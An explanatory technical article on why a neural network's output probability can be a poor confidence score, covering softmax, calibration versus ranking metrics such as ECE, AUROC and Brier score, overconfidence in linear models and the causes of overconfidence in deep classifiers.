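# Why a neural network's output probability can mislead as a measure of confidence, and what to use instead

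## What output probability is, and what a confidence score has to do

A neural network that classifies inputs or generates text assigns a probability to each answer it gives. An image classifier might assign 0.84 to "cat", while a translation system assigns a much smaller probability to the exact sentence it produces. This is the output probability, p(y|x), where y is the answer and x is the input. People who build on these models usually want to know how far they can trust a particular answer, so that they can send doubtful cases to a human or ask the user to rephrase. For this they need a confidence score, which is any number that indicates how likely an answer is to be correct. The output probability is the obvious candidate because the model already computes it and it lies between 0 and 1.

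Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, wrote that using output probability as a confidence score makes sense for linear models, but that in neural networks the probability is "no longer a good indicator of confidence", partly because the networks are nonlinear. Semantic parsing means turning a sentence into a formal expression, such as a database query or a line of code. A neural parser returns an expression for every input, even when that expression amounts to a random guess, so a user would want a warning in such cases.

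### From logits to a probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image classifier gives the logits 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts "cat" with an output probability of 0.84.

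The output probability depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. Larger differences give a higher output probability. If the logits were 6, 2 and 0, the classifier would still answer "cat", but the output probability would be 0.98. Nothing in the softmax formula relates the size of these differences to how often the classifier is right, so any such relationship has to come from training.

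Models that produce sequences repeat this step. They build an output out of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols), and at each position a softmax over the whole vocabulary gives a probability to every token that could come next. In the parser of Dong and colleagues, one network encodes the question q as vectors and a second network generates the formal expression a, one token at a time. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole expression:

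$$p(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{|a|} p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position t and $a_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. An expression of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Large language models factorise the probability of their outputs in the same way.

### The probability of an answer and the probability that it is correct

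The sequence probability is the chance that the model would produce exactly this string when sampling from its own distribution. It describes the model, but whether the string is a correct answer also depends on the world. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the question and the response, and notes that this often differs from the likelihood of the sequence. For instance, a language model that has made a mistake halfway through a calculation may give a very high probability to the wrong number that follows from it.

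An output's probability can be lower or higher than its chance of being correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives these strings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its most likely output has probability 0.5 but is certain to be correct. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin toss to illustrate the opposite case. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A system that aims to predict as many tosses correctly as possible should say "heads" every time. Its output probability for "heads" is then 1, but it is right 60 percent of the time.

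A classifier's output probability equals its chance of being correct when the model's conditional distribution matches the true one, meaning the actual frequency of each label among identical inputs. Suppose that among all handwritten digits that look exactly like a particular smudged one, 70 percent are fours and 30 percent are nines. A model whose softmax gives 0.7 to "4" and 0.3 to "9" will answer "4" and be right in 70 percent of such cases. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, add that if the two distributions match for every input, no other score is better for deciding which answers to throw out, a result known as Chow's rule.

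There is some reason to hope that a classifier's output probabilities will match the true ones. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. The expected loss is lowest only when the model reproduces the true conditional distribution, a standard result restated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) gave short proofs of the same property for this loss and for squared error. Richard and Lippmann also checked it on artificial data that they had generated from known probabilities. Three kinds of network estimated those probabilities closely, but the estimates got worse with less training data or a smaller network.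 Their conditions for a good estimate were enough data, a network complex enough for the problem, and training data that contain the classes in their real proportions.

Language models also learn from raw text the distribution of what people write, and even a perfect copy of that distribution need not match the facts. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. For predictions, they say the output probability matches the probability of the event if the underlying estimate is accurate and the system produces its answers in proportion to that estimate, instead of always giving the likeliest one. The coin predictor can have a perfectly accurate estimate and still fail the second condition.

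### Two meanings of "posterior"

Much of the literature calls p(y|x) the "posterior probability", which causes confusion because "posterior" has a second use in the same field. In general, a posterior is a probability that takes some evidence into account. Richard and Lippmann, and Dong and colleagues, use the term with the input as the evidence. The posterior of a class C given an input X follows from Bayes' rule, p(C|X) = p(X|C) p(C) / p(X), and the network estimates p(C|X) directly.

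In Bayesian statistics applied to neural networks, the evidence is the training data, and the unknown is the network's own weights. The posterior p(ω | data) then says how plausible each setting ω of the weights is after training. To make a prediction, a Bayesian averages over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \text{data})\, d\omega$$

An ordinary network uses a single setting of the weights, so its softmax doesn't reflect other settings that fit the training data equally well but would give a different answer. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) were referring to this in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* when they wrote that softmax outputs are "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". A network can therefore supply a posterior over classes without having a posterior over weights, and "output probability" refers only to the posterior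 over classes.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if its values match frequencies: of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. A score ranks well if correct answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that these are independent requirements, and that a score can meet either one while failing the other completely.

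Suppose a model makes ten predictions and gets six right. Score A gives every answer 0.6, the model's average accuracy. Score B varies from answer to answer.

| Prediction | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.88 |
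| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated because 60 percent of the answers with a score of 0.6 are correct, but it doesn't help a user find the four wrong answers. Score B ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it is overconfident. It averages 0.92 on a set where the accuracy is 0.6, so a user who took a score of 0.88 at face value would be badly misled.

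The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Exact scores rarely repeat often enough for anyone to count successes at each value, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, for example from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

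$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Under score A, all ten predictions fall into one bin, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0. Score B splits the predictions into two bins. The upper bin holds the six correct answers, with average confidence 0.97 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.03. The lower bin holds the four wrong answers, with average confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.85. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.85, or about 0.36.

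A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Score A has a single point, on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6). Score B has one point just above the diagonal, at (0.97, 1), and another far below it, at (0.85, 0). As Guo and colleagues warn, the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

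The common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten predictions contain 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Score A ties on all of them, which gives 0.5, the same as random guessing. Score B orders all 24 correctly, which gives 1. If prediction 7 had a score of 0.965 instead of 0.88, two correct answers would score below it and the AUROC would drop to 22/24, or about 0.92. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it also works for scores that were never intended as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for this reason, to compare the confidence that models state in words with the rate at which repeated answers agree.

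The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Score A comes to (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Score B comes to 0.29, almost all of it from the four wrong answers. Score A does better, even though it does not separate right answers from wrong ones, because B's numbers are so far off. The Brier score does have an advantage over ECE. Giving every answer the average accuracy, as score A does, can push ECE towards zero, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the Brier score reaches its expected minimum only when the probabilities match the true ones. All of these measures have weaknesses that matter in a serious test. For example, ECE depends on the choice of bins.

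Some outputs are partly right, so labeling each one "correct" or "wrong" is too coarse. Dong and colleagues graded each parse by its F1 score, which measures its overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare confidence with grades like these, one can use Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. It is 1 if ranking the outputs by confidence and by quality gives the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

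Whether a user needs good ranking or calibration depends on how they use the score. Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough for any use that only separates high scores from low ones. Someone who wants to filter out 20 percent of cases, or keep the error rate among the remaining answers below 5 percent, can find the right cut-off on labelled validation data, and it does not matter whether that cut-off is 0.91 or 0.5. Calibration is necessary when a person reads the score as a probability, a rule refers to its value ("act if the risk exceeds 0.8"), or another program combines it with probabilities from elsewhere.

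The two failures also differ in how hard they are to repair. Score B only needs rescaling. Mapping every value above 0.9 to 1 and every other value to 0 would bring both its ECE and its Brier score on these ten predictions to zero. More generally, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that if a score ranks predictions by their true chance of being correct, some order-preserving function will calibrate it. Finding that function requires labelled data but no change to the model. No function can fix score A, because it would have to map the same input, 0.6, to different outputs. When a score ranks predictions poorly, as A does, a different score is needed.

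Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues define it with respect to a particular distribution of inputs. Score A's value of 0.6 is calibrated on questions where the model gets 60 percent right, but it is twice what it should be on harder questions where the model gets 30 percent right.

A trained network already produces an output probability, while every alternative measure of confidence requires labelled data, extra computation or both. Users therefore need to know when they can read that probability as confidence.

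## Are the probabilities of linear classifiers reliable?

Dong and colleagues give one reason to trust a linear model's output probability: the score rises as positive evidence accumulates. They cite one earlier paper and say neural models are less reliable because the function they learn is complicated and nonlinear, and because it often overfits the training data. They tested only a neural parser, so they don't compare it with a linear one.

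### How a linear classifier adds up evidence

Logistic regression is the standard linear classifier that outputs a probability. For two classes, coded 1 and 0, it multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results to get a logit z, and applies the logistic function σ, which is the two-class form of softmax:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w \cdot x = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

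Solving for z gives z = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of class 1. Each feature therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the other features are. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has a weight of 1.2 for the word "moving", 1.0 for "funny", and 0 for all other words. A review with "moving" has log-odds of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77 of being positive. If it also contains "funny", the log-odds are 2.2 and the probability is 0.90. In a neural network, the effect of "funny" can depend on the words around it, so adding a positive word may lower the log-odds.

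Dong and colleagues correctly describe how the linear score behaves, but their description fits any positive weights. If both weights were doubled, the score would still grow with the evidence, but the review with both words would get a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.90. At most one of these numbers can match the share of such reviews that are positive. Whether the model gives the right probability depends on how it learns its weights.

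### What the fitting procedure guarantees

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the log loss on the training examples:

$$L(w) = -\sum_i \bigl[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\bigr]$$

The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). For a single example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is therefore −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p, which simplifies to p − y. The logit is w · x, so the chain rule multiplies this by x. At the minimum the derivatives over all examples add up to zero:

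$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, x_i = 0$$

This is one equation for each feature. Most models include a constant feature that is always 1, and its equation means that the predictions and the labels have the same sum, so the average prediction equals the share of positive examples. Similarly, if a feature is 1 when a review contains "funny" and 0 otherwise, and 70 percent of the reviews with "funny" are positive, then the average prediction for those reviews is 0.70. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding them up shows that the sum of (p − y)z is zero. Scaling all the weights by a common factor would therefore not lower the loss, which means that the predictions on the training data are overall neither too extreme nor too cautious.

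These useful properties do not guarantee calibration. Calibration concerns examples that receive the same predicted probability, but the equations only fix averages over examples that share a feature. The equations also hold only on the training data. A model that has learned chance patterns in the training labels still satisfies them exactly, and its overconfidence appears only on new examples.

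The same equations can also hold for a neural network. The last layer of a neural classifier is a logistic or softmax regression on the activations of the layer before it, so the equations hold for those activations if training reaches a minimum of the plain log loss. If the equations were enough to make a linear model's probabilities trustworthy, they would also make a network's probabilities trustworthy.

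Naive Bayes is also a linear classifier, but its probabilities can be less reliable than those of logistic regression. Both add a fixed amount to the log-odds for each word, but naive Bayes estimates each word's weight separately, as if words occurred independently within each class. When two words usually appear together, such as "happy" and "birthday", it counts much of the same evidence twice. In *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) deleted any smileys from 100,000 tweets and trained both kinds of classifier to predict which tweets had contained one. Naive Bayes classified slightly better, with an F1 score of 73.8 percent against 72.9 for logistic regression, but its calibration error, the root mean square gap between probability and frequency, was 0.105 against 0.041. Both models gave high probabilities that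 were too high and low ones that were too low. Both also add up evidence in the same way, so adding it up that way can't be what makes a probability reliable.

### The paper behind the claim

Dong and colleagues' source on the effect of nonlinearity is *Learning when to skim and when to read* (Johansen and Socher, 2017), a paper about saving computing time. Johansen and Socher used two models to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The faster one, a "bag-of-words" model, averaged the vectors that represent the words of a sentence, ignoring their order. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words in sequence, and it took more than eight times as long. On validation data, the bag-of-words model was right 82 percent of the time and the LSTM 88 percent.

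They compared two ways of deciding which sentences needed the LSTM. The first ran the faster model and passed a sentence to the LSTM if the output probability fell below a threshold. The second trained a decision network to predict where the LSTM would be right and the faster model wrong. They judged each strategy by its average accuracy over the range of possible time savings, which they call AUC, though it is not the AUROC used for ranking quality. On test data both strategies scored 85.49, compared with 83.77 for choosing between the two models at random.

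The bag-of-words model was nonlinear, since it passed the averaged word vectors through a two-layer neural network. Its output probability worked as well as the decision network, which was trained for the purpose. This is evidence only about how the probabilities rank inputs, because a threshold doesn't need calibrated scores. The two methods may also have tied partly because the decision network was weak. It took its input from the bag-of-words model's last hidden layer, and Johansen and Socher suspect that it may have learned to imitate that model's probabilities. Still, the paper contains no argument that nonlinearity makes output probabilities unreliable, and its main result is evidence against that claim.

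The accompanying blog post, Salesforce's *Learning When to Skim and When to Read*, comes closer to the claim. In its plots of accuracy against output probability, accuracy rises clearly for the faster model, but the pattern is much less obvious for the LSTM, which, according to the post, "overfits the training set and only provides confident answers". The LSTM often reached about 99 percent accuracy on its training data. Since both models are nonlinear, nonlinearity alone can't explain the difference. It may contribute indirectly, because a more flexible function can fit more of the noise in the training labels. But if overfitting is the cause, a linear model that overfits should be overconfident too.

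### Overconfidence in a correct linear model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, tested this in a setting that favours the linear model. Each input consists of d independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the true probability of label 1 is exactly σ(w* · x) for some fixed weights w*. The model is therefore well specified, meaning that its form is right and only the weights are unknown. Logistic regression estimates them from n labelled examples, with n well above d and without regularisation, which would penalise large weights. For a stated probability p above 0.5, the overconfidence is

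$$\Delta_p = p - P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat p(X) = p\bigr)$$

where p̂(X) is the probability that the fitted model gives to label 1.

Their theorem applies when n and d both grow while d/n stays fixed at a small value. For every p between 0.5 and 1, the overconfidence then converges to a positive number, approximately a constant times d/n. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves this overconfidence, but it stays positive. Symmetrically, predicted probabilities below 0.5 are too low. So even a model of exactly the right form, with more data than weights, gives probabilities that are too extreme.

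The explanation lies in the geometry of the weights. The direction of the weight vector determines which inputs get higher scores than others, and its length determines how fast the probability approaches 0 or 1 as an input moves away from the boundary between the classes. Fitting to a finite sample gets both slightly wrong. The fitted weights ŵ exploit chance patterns in the training labels, which make the classes look easier to tell apart than they are, so ŵ comes out too long. It also points away from w* by some angle θ. Bai and colleagues show that, among inputs with a stated probability of p, the true frequency of label 1 is

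$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w^*\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w^*\rVert \sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ⁻¹(p) is the logit that corresponds to p. In the first term, the true log-odds are smaller than the stated ones whenever ŵ is too long or misdirected. The second term is the part of the true log-odds that the fitted weights miss. It averages to zero, but it still matters because σ flattens out towards 1: an upward swing in the log-odds raises the probability less than an equal downward swing lowers it. The average moves towards 0.5.

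In the simplest case, the fitted weights point in exactly the right direction but are 25 percent too long. A stated probability of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of log 9, or 2.20. Dividing by 1.25 gives the true log-odds, 1.76, and σ(1.76) is 0.85. By the same calculation, a stated 0.60 should be 0.58 and a stated 0.99 should be 0.975. At a stated 0.99, errors are therefore two and a half times as common as the model's probability implies. Stretching the weights does not change the order of the scores.

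The errors can be much larger than this with five examples per feature, although statistics students often learn that five or ten are enough for logistic regression. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated such a case with 4,000 examples and 800 features. The fitted weights were on average about 1.5 times their true size. If that were the only error, a stated 0.90 would really be 0.81. But the individual weights also varied more than the textbook formula predicts, with a standard deviation of about 4.75 instead of 2.66, and this turns the weight vector away from the right direction. With both errors included, the formula above gives a true frequency of about 0.7 for a stated 0.90.

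### How far the result extends

Bai and colleagues had to assume normally distributed inputs to calculate the limit exactly. In simulations with just 100 features and between 4 and 100 examples per feature, the overconfidence closely matched their prediction. They also ran logistic regression on real images from five classes of CIFAR10, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features per image. The classifier was overconfident on the test images, and more so when they replaced the real labels with labels drawn at random from a fitted linear model. The linear form is correct for those labels, so a wrong form can't explain that overconfidence.

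The theorem assumes that the number of features grows with the number of examples. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, classical theory implies that the calibration error shrinks towards zero and is about as likely to be underconfidence as overconfidence. The result therefore matters most for models with many weights relative to their data. It also depends on the shape of the logistic function. Bai and colleagues constructed a different S-shaped function for which a correctly specified model is slightly underconfident, though in their simulation this happened only for predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

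In practice, a more important limit is that the theorem covers only unregularised models. The usual penalty, on the squared length of the weights, shortens them, and Bai and colleagues note that this generally reduces the calibration error as long as it doesn't turn the weights too far from the right direction. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, derived exact formulas for a similar setting with the penalty included. The classifier was overconfident with a weak penalty and underconfident with a strong one. They also compared choosing the penalty's strength by the lowest error rate on validation data with choosing it by the lowest log loss. Accuracy was almost the same either way, but in most of the settings they tried, using log loss led to much less overconfidence.

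### When the weights grow without bound

The analysis so far assumes that the training loss has a minimum, but it has none when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear boundary puts every example on its correct side. Consider a model with one feature and two training examples, one at x = 1 with label 1 and one at x = −1 with label 0. A weight of 1 gives each correct label a probability of 0.73, a weight of 5 gives 0.993 and a weight of 10 gives 0.99995. Each increase lowers the loss, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

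Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens when gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, runs on such data. After t steps the weights are approximately

$$w(t) \approx \hat w \log t$$

where ŵ here is a fixed vector, perpendicular to the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The direction of the weights settles down while their length keeps growing. For the training examples closest to the boundary, the logit of the correct label is about log t, so the probability that the model gives to the wrong label is roughly proportional to 1/t. Training for a thousand times as many steps makes that probability about a thousand times smaller, even if the boundary has hardly moved and the model classifies new examples no better than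 before.

Some new examples will fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and the model's confidence in those errors grows along with the weights. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the widest-margin boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The error rate may fall at the same time. In a convolutional network for images, they found that the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

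Separable data are common. If there are at least as many features as examples, and no example's features are a weighted sum of the others', a linear boundary can separate any assignment of labels. A text classifier with one feature for every distinct word can easily have that many features. Data can also be separable with fewer features than examples. In one noisy setting that Clarté and colleagues studied, this happened whenever there were fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature. The unregularised classifier then gave nearly every input a probability close to 0 or 1. Among the few inputs it gave a probability of 0.75, the true frequency approached one half.

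Stopping training early can prevent this. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied well-specified models with noisy labels and at least as many features as examples. They proved that gradient descent stopped at the right moment gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. If the same model trains to convergence on the same data, some calibration error always remains. The right moment in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so practitioners have to look for it by tracking the log loss on held-out data.

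### When to trust a linear model's probability

A linear model's probability is reliable if the true log-odds are close to a weighted sum of the features. Small departures from this do little harm. Clarté and colleagues generated their labels from a slightly different S-shaped curve than the logistic one, and in the case they plotted, the calibration error levelled off at about 0.001 however much data they added. The harm is greater when the true relationship has a different overall shape. For example, three equally large groups of patients might have low, normal and high body temperature, coded −1, 0 and 1, with 50, 10 and 50 percent of them seriously ill. The best weight for temperature is then zero, so logistic regression gives everyone the average risk of 0.37. That number is calibrated over all the patients, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to examine first. Adding the square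 of the temperature as a feature would solve the problem. A small neural network would too, so in this case the nonlinearity that Dong and colleagues blame would improve the probabilities.

The model also needs many training examples for each weight. Sur and Candès's simulation shows that five are too few without regularisation. Overconfidence shrinks in proportion to d/n, so fifty per weight would remove most of it. When data are scarcer, the probabilities depend on a penalty or a stopping time, which the user should choose by held-out log loss. Another remedy is to refit only a slope and an intercept for the trained model's logits on held-out data. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, proved that, with a large enough held-out set, this can calibrate a linear classifier even when the number of features is comparable to the number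 of training examples. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a link between logit and probability that closely resembles the logistic function.

Finally, calibration depends on the mix of inputs, so new inputs should come from the same population as the training data. The exception is a model with exactly the right form and weights, which gives correct probabilities for any mix as long as the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If the film-review classifier is applied to restaurant reviews, "moving" and "funny" still add 2.2 to the log-odds, but the training data no longer support the resulting probability of 0.90.

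## Why deep networks become overconfident

Deep networks can become overconfident in the same two ways as linear classifiers. Training can keep increasing their logits after it has stopped improving their answers, and they can give high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in the training data. Nonlinearity has less to do with the second problem, but it makes the first much more common because a flexible network can fit almost any training set.

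### Training beyond the right answer

Once a network classifies the training examples correctly, the weights of its last layer can keep growing, like those of logistic regression on separable data. This growth lowers the log loss, usually called cross-entropy in deep learning, and raises the network's confidence without changing its answers. Logistic regression uses the features it is given, but a large network can usually learn features that separate all the training examples.

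Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and on every input the logit of the chosen class exceeds the other by the same margin. The network is right on all the training examples and on 90 percent of the test examples. If its weights grow so that the margin doubles, and then doubles again, the figures change as follows:

| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
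| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 90% |

The test loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, where the confidence is 0.90. Beyond that point, a larger margin barely lowers the loss on correct answers, while the loss on each wrong answer is about equal to the margin. But the network gets every training example right, so the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows past 2.2. *Socrates Loss* (2026) cites earlier work showing that as real networks train with cross-entropy, their confidence on the examples they get wrong tends to rise.

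The margin would stop growing if some wrong answers remained in the training objective. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes such a classifier. It refines its prediction in several steps using the same weights, and its early predictions are often wrong because the evidence is still ambiguous. Training penalizes confident mistakes at that stage so heavily that the best logit size is finite. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this classifier was as accurate as one with standard training.

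With standard training, the logits can become very large. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found that, in the networks it compared, they were about 15 times as large after training with cross-entropy as after training with squared error. *ADS-C* (2026) found that the median output probability of ordinary image classifiers was above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. If those probabilities were calibrated, the classifiers would make at most one mistake per 100,000 images in the more confident half of the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median was 0.994.

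### From small networks to deep ones

Older neural networks often had good probabilities. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training examples for each. The neural networks' reliability diagrams had points close to the diagonal, and only one problem seemed to benefit a little from recalibration. Logistic regression did about as well. However, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and plotted the best-calibrated one for each problem, so their diagrams show that a nonlinear network can have reliable probabilities, but not how often an arbitrary network does.

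Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their time were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, they compared an older five-layer LeNet with a newer 110-layer ResNet. The LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

To find out what had changed, they varied four properties of networks trained on the same images:

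- **Depth.** They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image.) The ECE grew substantially with depth.
- **Width.** They kept a ResNet at 14 layers and added filters. The ECE again grew substantially.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique standardises the activations inside a network to make training easier. In a six-layer network it improved accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, at both low and high learning rates.
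- **Weight decay.** This is the penalty on the squared length of the weights. In the 110-layer ResNet, a stronger penalty kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

Three of these results fit the explanation above. Deeper and wider networks can fit the training set more completely, after which training can reduce the loss only by making the logits larger, and weight decay limits their size. The effect of batch normalisation is harder to explain, and Guo and colleagues did not identify its cause. They also wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for any of the four, since changing a network's depth or width changes much else about it.

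Later work found a similar effect of depth within single networks. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) examined networks that produce an output after each of several layers so they can stop early on easy inputs. In a network with eight such outputs, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 65 percent at the first to 75 percent at the last, but the ECE also rose. The same happened in a vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images.

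### Why the loss can rise while accuracy improves

In the table above, accuracy stays the same while the test loss rises. In real training, accuracy can improve as the test loss rises, as it did in the convolutional network of Soudry and colleagues. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 250 passes through the data. Test error and test loss both dropped immediately. Then the test loss began to climb, while the error kept falling, from 29 to 27 percent. A developer choosing the most accurate model would have picked one from late in training, after its probabilities had deteriorated.

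Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain this by splitting the loss into two parts. Let f(X) be the model's predicted probabilities for an input X, and let C be the actual frequencies of the classes among all inputs that receive that same prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k C_k \log \frac{C_k}{f_k(X)}\Bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_k C_k \log C_k\Bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

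The calibration error is zero if the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies of the outcomes. It measures the same kind of mismatch as ECE, but in units of log loss. The refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that remains once you know the model's prediction and how often such predictions come true. It is also the lowest loss achievable by remapping the model's outputs, so it measures how well the model tells the classes apart.

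In the two-class example, the refinement error is 0.325 in every row, because larger margins neither add nor remove information about the label. The calibration error is 0.002 at a margin of 2, 0.093 at a margin of 4 and 0.475 at a margin of 8, so all of the increase in test loss comes from calibration error.

Berta and colleagues tracked both parts while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that they reach their minima at different times. The refinement error was still falling after the total validation loss had reached its lowest point. Stopping training at that point minimizes the total loss but neither of its parts. Guo and colleagues' ResNet probably also kept getting better at distinguishing the classes, while its growing overconfidence raised the loss by more than this improvement lowered it.

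This also happens without a neural network. Berta and colleagues analysed regularised logistic regression on two classes with normally distributed features. The refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while the calibration error also depends on its length. They showed that the penalty strength giving the best direction generally differs from the one giving the right length.

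### Newer image models

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become less calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Their main test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Several recent families, including vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. One large vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8 percent and an ECE of only 0.017.

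Within most families, the larger models were still slightly less calibrated. A smaller vision transformer, for example, had a lower ECE, 0.010, but an error rate of 19.4 percent. Longer pretraining (training on a large general collection of images before the actual task) had a similar effect. In one large ResNet, it cut the error rate from 23.2 to 17.6 percent but raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. The rise in ECE is what one would expect if confidence keeps growing during training, though it is small compared with the gain in accuracy.

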